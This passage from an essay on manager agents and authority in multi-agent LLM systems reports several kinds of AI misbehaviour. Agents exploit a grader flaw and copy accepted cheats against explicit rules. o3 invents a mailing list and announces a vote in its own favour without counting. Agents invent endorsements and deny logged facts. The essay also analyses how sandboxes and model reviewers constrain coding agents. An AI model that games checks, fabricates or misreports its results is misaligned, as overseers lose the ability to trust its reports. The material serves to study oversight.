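A larger experiment seems to count against managers in general. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, ran about 25,000 tasks with groups of 4 to 256 agents. In the main comparison, 16 agents handled tasks such as planning a company's move to a new security system. Under the Coordinator protocol, one agent assigned the others roles and they all worked at the same time. Under the Sequential protocol, the agents worked in a fixed order. Each read the finished work of those before it, then chose its own role or sat out.

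A separate model scored the solutions on a scale from 0.25 to 1. The Sequential groups scored higher with every model in the comparison:

| Model | Coordinator | Sequential | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.767 | 0.875 | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.738 | 0.829 | 12.4% |
| GLM-5 | 0.713 | 0.800 | 12.2% |

Dochkina presents this as a success for self-organisation, but the Sequential agents could also see what their predecessors had produced, whereas the agents under the Coordinator worked in parallel and could not build on each other's results. The Coordinator made a plan at the start, and the paper does not describe it as having to check the work afterwards. The experiment therefore tests assigning roles in advance and provides little evidence about review.

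GLM-5's results help to separate the effect of choosing roles from the effect of seeing finished work. In another test, it scored 0.519 when its agents chose their own roles and 0.574 when the roles were fixed, yet it gained 12 per cent under the Sequential protocol. Seeing finished work probably helped its agents more than choosing roles did. In a pilot with a smaller model, groups with full freedom but no view of each other's current work scored 0.503, below the Coordinator's 0.640 and the Sequential groups' 0.724. An agent that reads finished work before adding to it can notice a mistake, but it could also adopt one, such as a wrong delivery date, and a reader could not tell which had happened from a score for the plan's quality.

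### A shopkeeper and its chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a manager agent that approved real transactions. Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, run by an AI agent called Claudius. Claudius set prices, found suppliers and dealt with customers over Slack. It lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked it into discounts and free goods. For the second phase, Anthropic added a chief executive agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and told Claudius that "All financial decisions require CEO approval."

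Discounts then fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many, or about 89 per cent of the total.

Some of the restraint may therefore have moved losses from discounts to refunds. A 20 per cent discount on a ten-dollar item costs the shop two dollars, while a full refund costs it ten. Anthropic suggests that the shop may have started to make money in spite of its chief executive. But the totals do not prove that Cash caused either change. The shop also gained newer models, better tools and new locations during this period, and a shop that sells more will usually give more refunds.

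Cash had the formal right to decide every request, but it overruled Claudius on only about one in nine. By Aghion and Tirole's test of real authority, Claudius effectively decided most of the exceptions. Discounts may be different, because Claudius may have stopped making requests it expected Cash to refuse. If so, Cash had real control over discounts, through a rule Claudius followed without asking, but much less over the individual cases Claudius brought to it.

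Those cases depended on facts about customers, such as whether an order had gone wrong. Anthropic doesn't describe what Cash checked before approving a request. If Cash had only Claudius's account of the problem, it could judge whether the account justified a refund but not whether it was true. An employee who persuaded Claudius would then have persuaded Cash as well. Claudius did accept unsupported claims. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee said, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague, Mihir. Claudius believed it and later announced that Mihir was the actual chief executive, and the project's overseers had to give the post back to Cash.

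Cash also ran on the same model as Claudius and, in Anthropic's view, shared many of its blind spots. An employee once proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash, the chief executive, praised the idea, researched the price, listed suppliers and suggested terms for 400 pounds of onions. Neither agent noticed that a 1958 United States law bans such contracts, and they dropped the plan only when another employee told them.

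Procedures helped more than the chief executive did. Claudius had been answering requests for new products immediately, with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Anthropic prompted it to check prices and delivery times with its research tools first. The inventory system also began to show what the shop had paid for each item, which made it harder to sell at a loss by accident. Quoted prices and waiting times increased, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts the procedures among its most effective changes, although it did not test them separately. Better prompts also helped, as did employees growing tired of haggling.

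These measures gave Claudius facts from outside the conversation when it would otherwise have guessed. They worked without giving any agent a higher rank. A second new agent, Clothius, which designed and sold custom merchandise, was also more successful than Cash. Anthropic attributes this partly to a clear division of work, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

### Missing and superficial checks

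*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,642 traces, or logs of complete runs, from seven frameworks. Human experts helped develop a list of 14 kinds of failure, and a language model then labelled the traces. Missing or incomplete checks made up 8.2 per cent of the failures, and incorrect checks made up 9.1 per cent. Runs that stopped too early accounted for another 6.2 per cent.

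Faulty checking thus accounts for about one failure in six. This is a share of recorded failures, so it doesn't show what proportion of systems lack a proper check. It may also understate the problem, because a fault in an early step counts as a failure of that step even when a good reviewer would have caught it. Cemri and colleagues also found flawed checks in successful runs. A reviewer that approves everything does no visible harm when the workers are right, so a record of successes is poor evidence that the reviewer works.

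Many agents assigned to verify work made only superficial checks. In the refund pipeline, such a reviewer would confirm that the ruling contains a date and that the arithmetic is correct, then approve the payment. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem in a forecasting experiment, where later agents in a chain gave a confident probability without checking that the evidence from earlier agents had any substance.

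Cemri and colleagues also tried two repairs on ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company. Giving senior agents the final word raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points, perhaps because it stopped junior agents from ending discussions too soon. Adding a verification step raised it by 15.6 points. This only suggests that verification helps more, because the comparison covers one framework and the two repairs changed different parts of it.

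Mistakes like the records agent's rarely appear in such lists. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed categories, and misreading a tool's output is among the rarest. Language models may seldom misread a database, or the misreadings may go unnoticed. Whoever labels a log can recognise one only if the log contains the correct row and they compare it with the answer, which is the check the other agents failed to make.

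### Evidence of the manager's own

These cases differ because some managers have their own evidence about the claim they review and others don't. Suppose the refund pipeline gains a manager that must approve every payment. If it reads only the policy agent's ruling, it sees dates that fit the thirty-day limit and approves the payment. If it can open the order, it finds the coffee machine's real delivery date and stops the payment.

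A manager without this evidence can't make up for it by being strict. Suppose ten of every hundred refund requests are based on a wrong date, and a manager that can't tell which ones refuses eleven at random, about the rate at which Cash refused requests. On average, it would refuse about one wrong request and ten correct ones. A manager that can check the date could refuse all ten wrong requests and pay the rest.

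A manager can get its own evidence without querying a database, by comparing reports from workers that used different sources. The orchestrators in the financial tasks received such reports, so one report could expose a gap in another. In the refund pipeline, the policy agent's ruling and the records agent's answer contain the same date because one copied it from the other. Since the two could not have disagreed, their agreement is not useful evidence that the date is correct.

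A manager can also miss an error when it has access to the right source. Cash could research the onion contract but still missed the law, and a manager that runs on the same model as the records agent might open the order and read the filter's row, as that agent did. The manager has to look up the specific fact on which the decision depends, preferably by a different method, such as a query that uses the item's number. In a simple task where every agent can already see all the facts, even a good manager adds cost and little benefit.

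The evidence for this condition is indirect, because none of these experiments kept a manager's powers fixed and varied only what it could check. Agachan and colleagues propose a test that comes close, in which work is sent back in some runs only when a verification tool reports a problem, and in others whenever the manager judges the quality too low. The test would also need tasks in which the workers make factual errors, because with almost perfect specifications even the best-informed manager would have had nothing to correct.

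## Shared falsehoods and copied cheating in long-running agent groups

A manager agent that opens the order can stop one wrong refund. But if the records agent has also written its wrong delivery date into a shared file on the customer, stopping that refund would not correct the file, and later agents would find the date there without asking the records agent. Agents that work together for weeks rely heavily on such notes, so a false claim can outlast the conversation in which it began.

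### A contact list that never existed

In AI Village, a public experiment by the research group AI Digest, agents running on different companies' models pursue a shared goal for weeks. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, each agent has its own computer and reads a group chat, which all the agents shared in 2025. After every 40 actions, the software prompts the agent to write down what it should remember. The agent then starts a new session with its notes but without the details behind them. When the notes get too long, it has to shorten them.

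In May and June 2025, the goal in AI Village was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. OpenAI's o3 was mainly responsible for finding a venue. According to the organisers' recap, *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, o3 made up a budget, a phone and a mailing list of 93 people, and sent one email to a venue in 26 days.

When o3 told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet thought it was being told to create a file and made an empty one with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name. o3, Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 then searched for the contacts for four days, even though several people repeatedly told them that the file had never existed. Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the helpdesk. The agents eventually accepted that there had never been a list. Tekofsky estimates in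 *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the episode took up more than eight hours of every agent's time.

AI Digest's timeline page, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, places the agents' discussion of the list a week before the organisers told them to stop looking for venues, while the recap places the list after that instruction. The recap is the better source, because a language model wrote the timeline's narrative, which carries a warning about inaccuracies. But the page also reproduces an organiser's message telling the agents that "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it". The message was about sign-up responses that the agents thought they had lost. These may have been from the same 93 people or a second invention.

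The belief lasted partly because the agents stored it in memory. Tekofsky found in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that o3 often made up placeholder data when it couldn't find the real data, and later treated it as real. This probably happened because o3 dropped the warning "this is made up" when it shortened its notes. The other agents had never seen such a warning. Once they had recorded the list, each new session began with notes that presented it as a fact. An expiry date on the entry could have prompted them to check again.

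The human corrections came through a chat open to any viewer, and some viewers played pranks on the agents, so the agents had some reason to doubt what they read there. Searching didn't show whether the list was imaginary either, since a search for a lost list would also find nothing.

Gemini emailed the other agents a picture it had made for the event, but they ignored it. AI Village's organisers could not say why a false claim entered the group's memory when real work did not.

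### Whether the others believed o3 because they depended on it

The agent o3 habitually acted as a coordinator. AI Digest's *o3*, a profile whose narrative is also machine-written, describes it as the agent that set up the group's spreadsheets and online forms. Tekofsky adds that o3 kept volunteering to lead projects or own their key documents. The other agents may have believed in the list because they relied on o3 for this kind of work.

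o3's position in the consultation graph can't explain this, because every agent read the same chat. o3 also had the lowest message rate of the four agents, at 13.9 an hour, although Tekofsky, in *The AI Village in Numbers*, attributes differences in chat volume mostly to each model's connection speed and the software around it.

AI Digest also counts how often agents ask each other to do something and what happens next. AI Digest's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* gives the same figures for an agent that rarely directed others:

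| | o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Active hours | 520 | 793 |
| Requests it made | 192 | 24 |
| Others agreed | 96% | 100% |
| Others followed through | 71% | 79% |
| Requests it received | 51 | 116 |

o3 made about twelve times as many requests per hour as Sonnet, but the other agents did not carry out a larger share of them. They carried out 71 per cent of o3's requests and 79 per cent of Sonnet's, a gap too small to show that they trusted Sonnet more. If they had left two more of Sonnet's 24 requests undone, the rates would have been equal. They also turned to Sonnet more often than to o3, about once every seven hours compared with once every ten.

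The agents agreed to almost every request, whoever made it. This fits the explanation in Tekofsky's review that belief in the list spread through "sycophantic agreement". If so, o3 misled the group because it made up more information than the others did, and the group would have accepted a mailing list from any member. But the figures cover o3's whole stay of more than seven months, and they measure how often agents agreed to requests, not whether they believed factual claims.

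The agents sometimes overruled o3. During the event project, viewers pressed the group to vote on whether o3 should remain leader. When asked for the result, o3 announced one in its own favour without checking the votes. Sonnet checked and found that 9 of the 13 votes were against o3, which then gave up the position. Sonnet could disprove this claim by counting the votes, but nobody had anything comparable to count for the mailing list.

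A later falsehood began with a different agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5. During a project to reduce poverty, the agents built a benefits-screening tool, which the charity Heifer International turned down. Sonnet told the group that the charity had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. Claude Opus 4.1 had received its own rejection from Heifer, and its notes contained both the rejection and Sonnet's claim, but it still wrote in emails that the charity was putting the tool into use around the world. Copying may explain only part of this, because the same models invented endorsements for their next project, a word game, without a false claim from a colleague to prompt them.

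Persuasiveness is another possible explanation, since o3 won the most debates in the Village and won games of Diplomacy, which involve negotiation. But if persuasiveness were the main cause, the other agents should have carried out o3's requests more often than Sonnet's.

An agent can direct a sizable share of a group's work without holding a rank. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated a July 2026 incident at OpenAI and estimated that one agent with no assigned rank sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

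### False beliefs among newer models

The organisers eventually removed o3 because it kept spreading invented information. Tekofsky reports that its successor, GPT-5.2, had not invented phones or budgets, and that agents from late 2025 were generally more truthful. But the group's habits have changed less. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, a 2026 field report for *Asterisk*, Kozobarich found that the agents' notes still preserved conclusions without the doubts attached to them. When several agents reached the same interpretation, the others treated the agreement as evidence.

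In one game, agents that rolled a one on a virtual die became secret saboteurs for the day. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it had rolled a one, and Claude Opus 4.5 pointed this out. Sonnet denied it. Another agent produced the timestamped log, but Sonnet insisted that its colleagues were confusing its private notes with the public chat. Some agents could not find the message, and Opus 4.5 apologised for spreading unverified information, even though the log supported its claim.

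Kozobarich also describes agents that spent a day searching for an imaginary document, which may not have been the mailing list, and treated human corrections as an attempt to deceive them. One agent later wrote a history of the Village, praising the group for trusting its shared experience over official statements. Any agent that reads this history will find in it a reason to discount later corrections.

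Agents do sometimes accept corrections. In June 2026 several agents spent hours on theories about why two days of the Village's records were empty, according to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5 External Memory System (Exomemory)*, another partly machine-written page. Claude Opus 4.7 then noticed that the days were a Saturday and a Sunday, when the Village does not run, and the others accepted this. Each agent could confirm the answer because the schedule was in its instructions. The answer also explained the missing records, whereas the people who said that the mailing list did not exist did not explain why the agents remembered it.

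An episode from August 2026 is closer to the refund pipeline, because the adviser had no control over the money. Claude Opus 4.6 had borrowed play money on a prediction market, and users were asking it to repay the loan. GLM-5.2, the group's well-being specialist, warned that the messages were a coordinated pressure campaign. About half an hour later, Opus 4.6 changed its notes to say it should ignore all pressure over the loan, and the next day it refused to repay. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, a reconstruction from the public logs by a viewer, floomf2653, argues that the specialist's warning led to the refusal. But a hacker had taken most of Opus 4.6's balance that afternoon, which could have made it defensive without any advice.

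### A library that every agent can read

A shared store can be a hub even though it isn't an agent. Clark's *Import AI 472* describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematics problems to 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their instructions forbade cheating. The agents could post on a public board and message each other, and they could all see a shared library of every solution that the automatic grader had accepted.

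After almost an hour, when the group had solved 37 problems, one agent found a flaw in the grader. Its method spread through the library and later through messages, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34. Clark gives the following breakdown:

| Response | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Used the flaw | 9% |
| Hesitated, then used it | 5% |
| Refused and objected | 24% |
| Did not notice | 62% |

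The library could have reached every agent, but most of them didn't notice the cheating while it was happening. Of the 38 that knew about it, 24 objected and 14 cheated. Each problem left the pool as soon as the grader accepted a solution, so a few fast cheaters were enough to use up the remaining problems.

Some of the agents that cheated had seen the grader accept cheated solutions into the library and concluded that the threat of punishment in their instructions was a bluff. The grader was allowed to accept solutions but not to change the rules, yet these agents took its decisions as evidence that the rules did not apply. Others worked honestly until agents that cheated had repeatedly reached solutions before them.

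The objectors posted warnings, filed reports and proposed repairs, and one stopped work in protest, but the cheating continued. Nobody was monitoring the feedback channel at the time, and the agents could not dispute an entry or remove it from the library. This was a single run, so the shares could be quite different in another.

### Accepted cheats in a team's record

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on how a shared record spreads cheating. They involved 20,111 agents, with an agent counted again in each round. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the fault. Agents could pass the test only by breaking an explicit rule. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

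Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' code from the previous round, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Ninety-four per cent of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in a record cheated themselves, compared with 4 per cent of those whose records contained only honest work.

That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the teams produced these records themselves. If a problem tempted nobody in the first round, it would probably tempt few agents in the second. In a later experiment, Vaid therefore decided how many accepted cheats each record contained:

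| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single accepted cheat had a large effect on all three models. But many Luna agents cheated with no example to copy, and the cause seems to be a sentence in the team instructions that said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated after Vaid removed it. As in the DeepMind swarm, agents judged what the system allowed by how the automatic check behaved.

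Which agent had written the cheat mattered much less, and there is little sign here that agents deferred to a particular teammate. Showing lone agents a working cheat with no named author raised the number that cheated from 4 to 12 out of 60, and naming an accepted teammate as the author made no difference. All 84 agents copied a cheat that planted records attributed to a teammate, and 72 of 84 copied it when the records presented it as their own earlier attempt.

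The choice of model could matter more than any of this. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid notes that an earlier Claude model readily copied cheats in another study, so the result may not hold for all Claude models.

### Rejections and warnings

Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the agent responsible, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", went on to cheat.

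Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, and they may learn the method from any cheat they can see. Rejecting a cheat withdraws the permission but leaves the method in the record. In that case, a reviewer would have to remove the rejected work as well as mark it to stop the copying. Vaid did not test this, and the objectors in the DeepMind swarm had no way to remove work.

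Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. In teams with one cheat that had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label. A warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 to 18 of 84 agents, but an honest agent's note in the record, above its own code, had almost no effect.

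Cheating carried over to a new problem less easily than the mailing-list error did between sessions. In one continuous conversation, 70 per cent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Notes on a finished problem may leave out whatever made cheating seem acceptable, whereas a note such as "we have a list" passes on the whole error.

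### Spread from neighbour to neighbour

For the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours and no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, when the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, the share ended at 12 per cent.

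Overall, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. These networks had no central agent and no accepted cheats, so a visible example can spread cheating without either. But copying may not explain the whole gap. A third of the agents, 3,055 in all, worked on the second problem, and none of them cheated, although each of their networks also contained a planted cheater. If the 2 per cent figure includes them, part of the gap reflects the difference between the problems.

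Seeing honest work fail also led some agents to cheat. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six teammates' correct code fail the faulty test, while none cheated when the record was empty. An agent can therefore learn from the record that honest work does not pass, even if none of its teammates cheat.

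## Measuring who can act alone in three coding agents

The agents that spread the mailing list and the cheats needed no special permission. According to the fourth claim, an auditor who studied only permission settings would miss such agents. A fair test of this claim needs a good measure of what the settings allow, because a crude one could miss a lot for reasons unrelated to advice. *AuthorityLens* provides a thorough measure by identifying, for each action a system might perform, the people and agents that would have to take part.

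The researchers applied it to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and Anomaly's OpenCode. A coding agent reads and changes files and runs commands on a computer. Each product has several modes, which differ in what the agent may do and when it must stop for approval.

### The smallest group that can bring about an outcome

A principal is a person or agent to whom a system grants permissions and attributes actions. An outcome is a result with a test for whether it has happened, such as money reaching a client's account. Requesting or approving the payment may contribute to that outcome but is not the outcome itself.

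A group of principals is sufficient for an outcome if the system's rules let its members bring it about without anyone else. It is a minimal sufficient coalition if it would stop being sufficient when any member left. The paper illustrates this with three banks, each of which may owe a client compensation:

| Bank | What the rules allow | Minimal sufficient coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| A | The case handler has no access to payments | None |
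| B | The case handler can pay directly | {case handler} |
| C | The case handler can only request a payment, and a reviewer can only approve it | {case handler, reviewer} |

If bank B hired a reviewer but still let the case handler pay directly, its only minimal coalition would be the case handler. The handler and the reviewer together would be sufficient, but not minimal, because the handler could pay without the reviewer.

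A coding agent can start other agents while it works, so the principals present may change. The researchers therefore collect the minimal coalitions from every situation that a mode permits. If an assistant can delete a file alone in even one of those situations, the mode does not guarantee that anyone else will have a say.

### Three measures

Let $\mathcal{X}^*$ be the list of outcomes under study and $\mathcal{H}_C(x)$ the set of minimal sufficient coalitions for outcome $x$ in mode $C$. Let $\mathcal{X}_C$ be the set of outcomes in $\mathcal{X}^*$ that have at least one such coalition. For each outcome $x$ in $\mathcal{X}_C$, $m_C(x)$ is the size of the smallest coalition in $\mathcal{H}_C(x)$.

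System Authority, $v_C$, is the share of the listed outcomes that the system can bring about. Authority Separation, $\bar m_C$, is the average number of principals that those outcomes require:

$$v_C=\frac{|\mathcal{X}_C|}{|\mathcal{X}^*|},\qquad \bar m_C=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}_C|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{X}_C}m_C(x).$$

Principal Authority, $a_C(p)$, scores a single principal $p$. For each outcome $x$, take the smallest minimal coalition to which $p$ belongs and call its number of members $s_x$. With $N$ outcomes on the list, the score is

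$$a_C(p)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{s_x}.$$

A principal earns 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner, 1/3 if it needs two, and nothing if it belongs to no minimal coalition. With the client's compensation as the only outcome, the banks score as follows:

| Bank | System Authority | Authority Separation | Case handler | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Undefined | 0 | – |
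| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The scores of different principals need not add up to 1. Suppose Ann can make a payment alone, while Ben and Cal can make it only together. *AuthorityLens* gives Ann 1 and the other two 1/2 each. The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit in game theory, gives Ann 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each. The researchers chose not to divide a fixed total because giving Ben and Cal joint power does not change what Ann can do.

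### What 13 configurations allow

The researchers listed 599 outcomes, including reading a password file, deleting a directory, restoring a database, deploying software and accepting a calendar invitation. A deployment counted only if the running application changed. They tested each outcome in 13 configurations, which gave 7,787 combinations. Because they supplied the reviewers' approvals themselves, the results show what can happen if a reviewer agrees but don't measure how often reviewers agree.

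The middle columns count outcomes by the number of principals they require:

| Configuration | One | Two | Three | Impossible | System Authority | Authority Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask or Auto | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 0.997 | 1.467 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build or Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 0.896 | 1.000 |
| Gemini Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.857 |
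| Gemini Default with review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 0.922 | 2.837 |
| Gemini Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.692 |
| Gemini Auto-edit with review | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 | 0.922 | 2.672 |
| Gemini Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.013 |
| Gemini Yolo with review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.993 |
| Gemini Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 0.127 | 1.092 |
| Gemini Plan with review | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 | 0.127 | 1.947 |

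Codex normally works in a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox typically limits the agent to the current project folder, and network access is off by default. The user approves steps beyond the boundary in Ask mode, while a separate model called the Guardian approves them in Auto mode. Full Access removes both the sandbox and the approval step.

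In Codex, Full Access adds only two outcomes to the 597 already possible: changing a password and switching to another user group, both through a session that is already open. The larger change is in how many outcomes the assistant can bring about without anyone else's agreement, which rises from 318 of 597 (53 per cent) in Ask and Auto to all 599 in Full Access.

Ask and Auto have the same profile because they require approval for the same outcomes. OpenAI's documentation for the automatic reviewer, *Auto-review*, calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". OpenAI says it uses a separate agent because the main agent is trained to finish the user's task, which puts it under pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle.

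Gemini's Default, Auto-edit and Yolo modes can all bring about the same 552 outcomes, but the user must confirm 473 of them in Default, 382 in Auto-edit and 7 in Yolo. The same outcomes remain possible when an optional model reviewer called Conseca is turned on, but it adds one required participant to every outcome except the 11 that finish before the review begins.

A mode's name is a poor guide to what an agent can do in it. Gemini and OpenCode both have a Plan mode, meant for planning rather than making changes. Gemini's version removes the tool for running commands, which cuts the possible outcomes from 552 to 76. OpenCode's version blocks the usual file-editing tool but still allows commands, which can also edit files. It therefore allows the same 537 outcomes as the ordinary Build mode, and an agent can bring about each of them alone.

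These results apply to particular versions of the products from August 2026. All outcomes have equal weight, so reading one file counts as much as deploying an application. If the researchers overlooked a way to bring about an outcome, System Authority could be higher than reported and the number of required participants lower.

### When a new agent divides power and when it does not

In Codex Ask, the assistant can bring about 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user's approval. Its Principal Authority is therefore

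$$a=\frac{318+279/2}{599}=\frac{457.5}{599}\approx0.764.$$

The study counts only what the user contributes through Codex, so the user can't bring about any of the outcomes alone and scores (279/2)/599, or 0.233. In Auto mode, the Guardian reviews the same 279 outcomes but scores 0.457 because it can also run commands and bring about 134 outcomes by itself, 104 of which involve only reading. Replacing the user with the Guardian leaves the main assistant's power unchanged but adds a second agent that can bring about some outcomes alone.

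The scores for other agents depend on whether they can act alone or must act jointly:

| Configuration | Main assistant | User | Model reviewer | Helper agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask | 0.764 | 0.233 | – | 0.764 each |
| Codex Full Access | 1.000 | – | – | 1.000 each |
| OpenCode Build | 0.896 | 0.000 | – | 0.896 each |
| Gemini Yolo | 0.916 | 0.006 | – | Generalist 0.916, Investigator 0.115, CLI Help 0.000 |
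| Gemini Yolo with review | 0.468 | 0.004 | 0.450 | Generalist 0.468, Investigator 0.067, CLI Help 0.000 |

A Codex assistant can start other assistants with the same permissions and approval rules as its own. The researchers call this replication, meaning that a new agent can do what an existing one could already do, without needing the existing agent's consent. The original assistant keeps its score of 0.764 however many others it starts. If it started nine, all ten would have that score, and an outcome that needed only one agent before would still need only one.

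Conseca is an example of separation, in which the system requires a new participant's consent. Conseca lowers the assistant's score from 0.916 to 0.468 in Gemini's Yolo mode, because most outcomes that scored 1 for the assistant now score 1/2. The score falls only where the assistant cannot act without the reviewer.

Adding agents therefore doesn't always divide power, and it can remove a check. OpenCode's main agents need the user's approval to use the built-in reading tool on a project's .env file, which often holds passwords. A helper agent called Explore can open the file with the same tool without asking. If that tool were the only way to read the file, adding Explore would reduce the number of participants needed to read it from two, a main agent and the user, to one.

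### Advisers outside every coalition

*AuthorityLens* counts both the agent that carries out an action and any reviewer whose approval the action requires. It doesn't count an agent for starting a helper or giving it a task, since the researchers treat this as preparation. The paper doesn't discuss advisers, but its definitions imply that an agent that only answers questions belongs to no minimal coalition if the system's rules let the others act without its answer. It therefore scores zero, even if the others always do what its answers suggest.

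In the refund pipeline, suppose the outcome is a refund on a case that is already open, and the payment service requires a ruling from the policy agent. The only minimal coalition is then the policy agent and the payment agent, which score 1/2 each. The records agent scores zero, although its wrong date determined the outcome.

The records agent isn't part of the minimal coalition, because the policy agent relies on it by habit and the shop's rules don't require its answer. The policy agent does need a delivery date to apply the thirty-day limit, and *AuthorityLens* counts a user whose input a program needs in order to finish. But the policy agent could take the date from the customer's message, or rule without one, and the payment service would still accept the ruling.

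Changing the rules would change the records agent's score, but not for the right reason. If the payment service required a delivery record signed by the records agent, that agent would join the coalition and score 1/3, even if the policy agent didn't use the date in the record. If an auditor added reading an order to the list of outcomes, the records agent would score 1 for it, which would reflect its access to the database rather than its effect on payments.

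The same gap affects the coding agents. Gemini's CLI Help answers questions from the product's documentation and scores zero. The Investigator searches a project's code and scores 0.115 without model review, for the 69 reading outcomes it can bring about. If the main assistant deletes the wrong file because of a mistaken report from either helper, *AuthorityLens* attributes the deletion to the assistant and any required approvers. The study did not test how often the assistant follows such reports.

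An older definition of authority does include advisers. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permission, what a program can do directly, from authority, which also includes the effects it can cause through other programs. In its example, Bob doesn't have permission to read a password file, but Alice does and sends him copies, so Bob has the authority to read it. By this definition, the records agent has authority over refunds because it can cause a refund through the policy agent.

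This kind of authority is harder to calculate. Miller and Shapiro note that an auditor who looks only at which programs can reach which others gets an upper limit on it. In the refund pipeline, all five agents fall within that limit, since even the notifier could affect what the payment agent does by asking it a question. To single out the records agent, the auditor would also have to know how the other agents respond to what they receive.

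### Power before the vote

Researchers who study voting have met the same problem. Their standard power indices start from the votes people cast and ignore any influence on those votes. *On some properties of the Hoede-Bakker index* (Rusinowska and de Swart, 2007) gives the example of a family that approves a plan only if both parents vote for it. The mother makes up her own mind, the father always votes as she prefers, and the child's vote doesn't count. The mother therefore decides everything, and the paper calls her a hidden dictator. Judged only by the votes, the parents have equal power, since either can block a plan.

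The Hoede-Bakker index starts from what each person would prefer without any influence. For person $k$ in a group of $n$, it is

$$HB(k)=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{i:\,i_k=1}gd(Bi).$$

Here $i$ is a list of everyone's initial preferences, and the sum covers every list in which person $k$ prefers yes. The function $B$ turns preferences into votes, taking influence into account. The function $gd$ is 1 if the group approves and −1 if it rejects. When the mother prefers yes, the family approves in all four combinations of the others' preferences, so she scores 4/4 = 1. When the father prefers yes, the family approves in the two combinations where the mother also prefers yes and rejects in the other two, so he scores 0.

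For the refund pipeline, treat an agent's preference as the ruling it would favour on its own evidence. Suppose that at first the policy and payment agents both go by the records agent's answer. Then suppose that the policy agent starts checking the order itself and the payment agent follows its ruling. The two methods give these scores:

| Agent | Principal Authority in both cases | Hoede-Bakker, records agent followed | Hoede-Bakker, policy agent checks |
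|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Policy | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Payment | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

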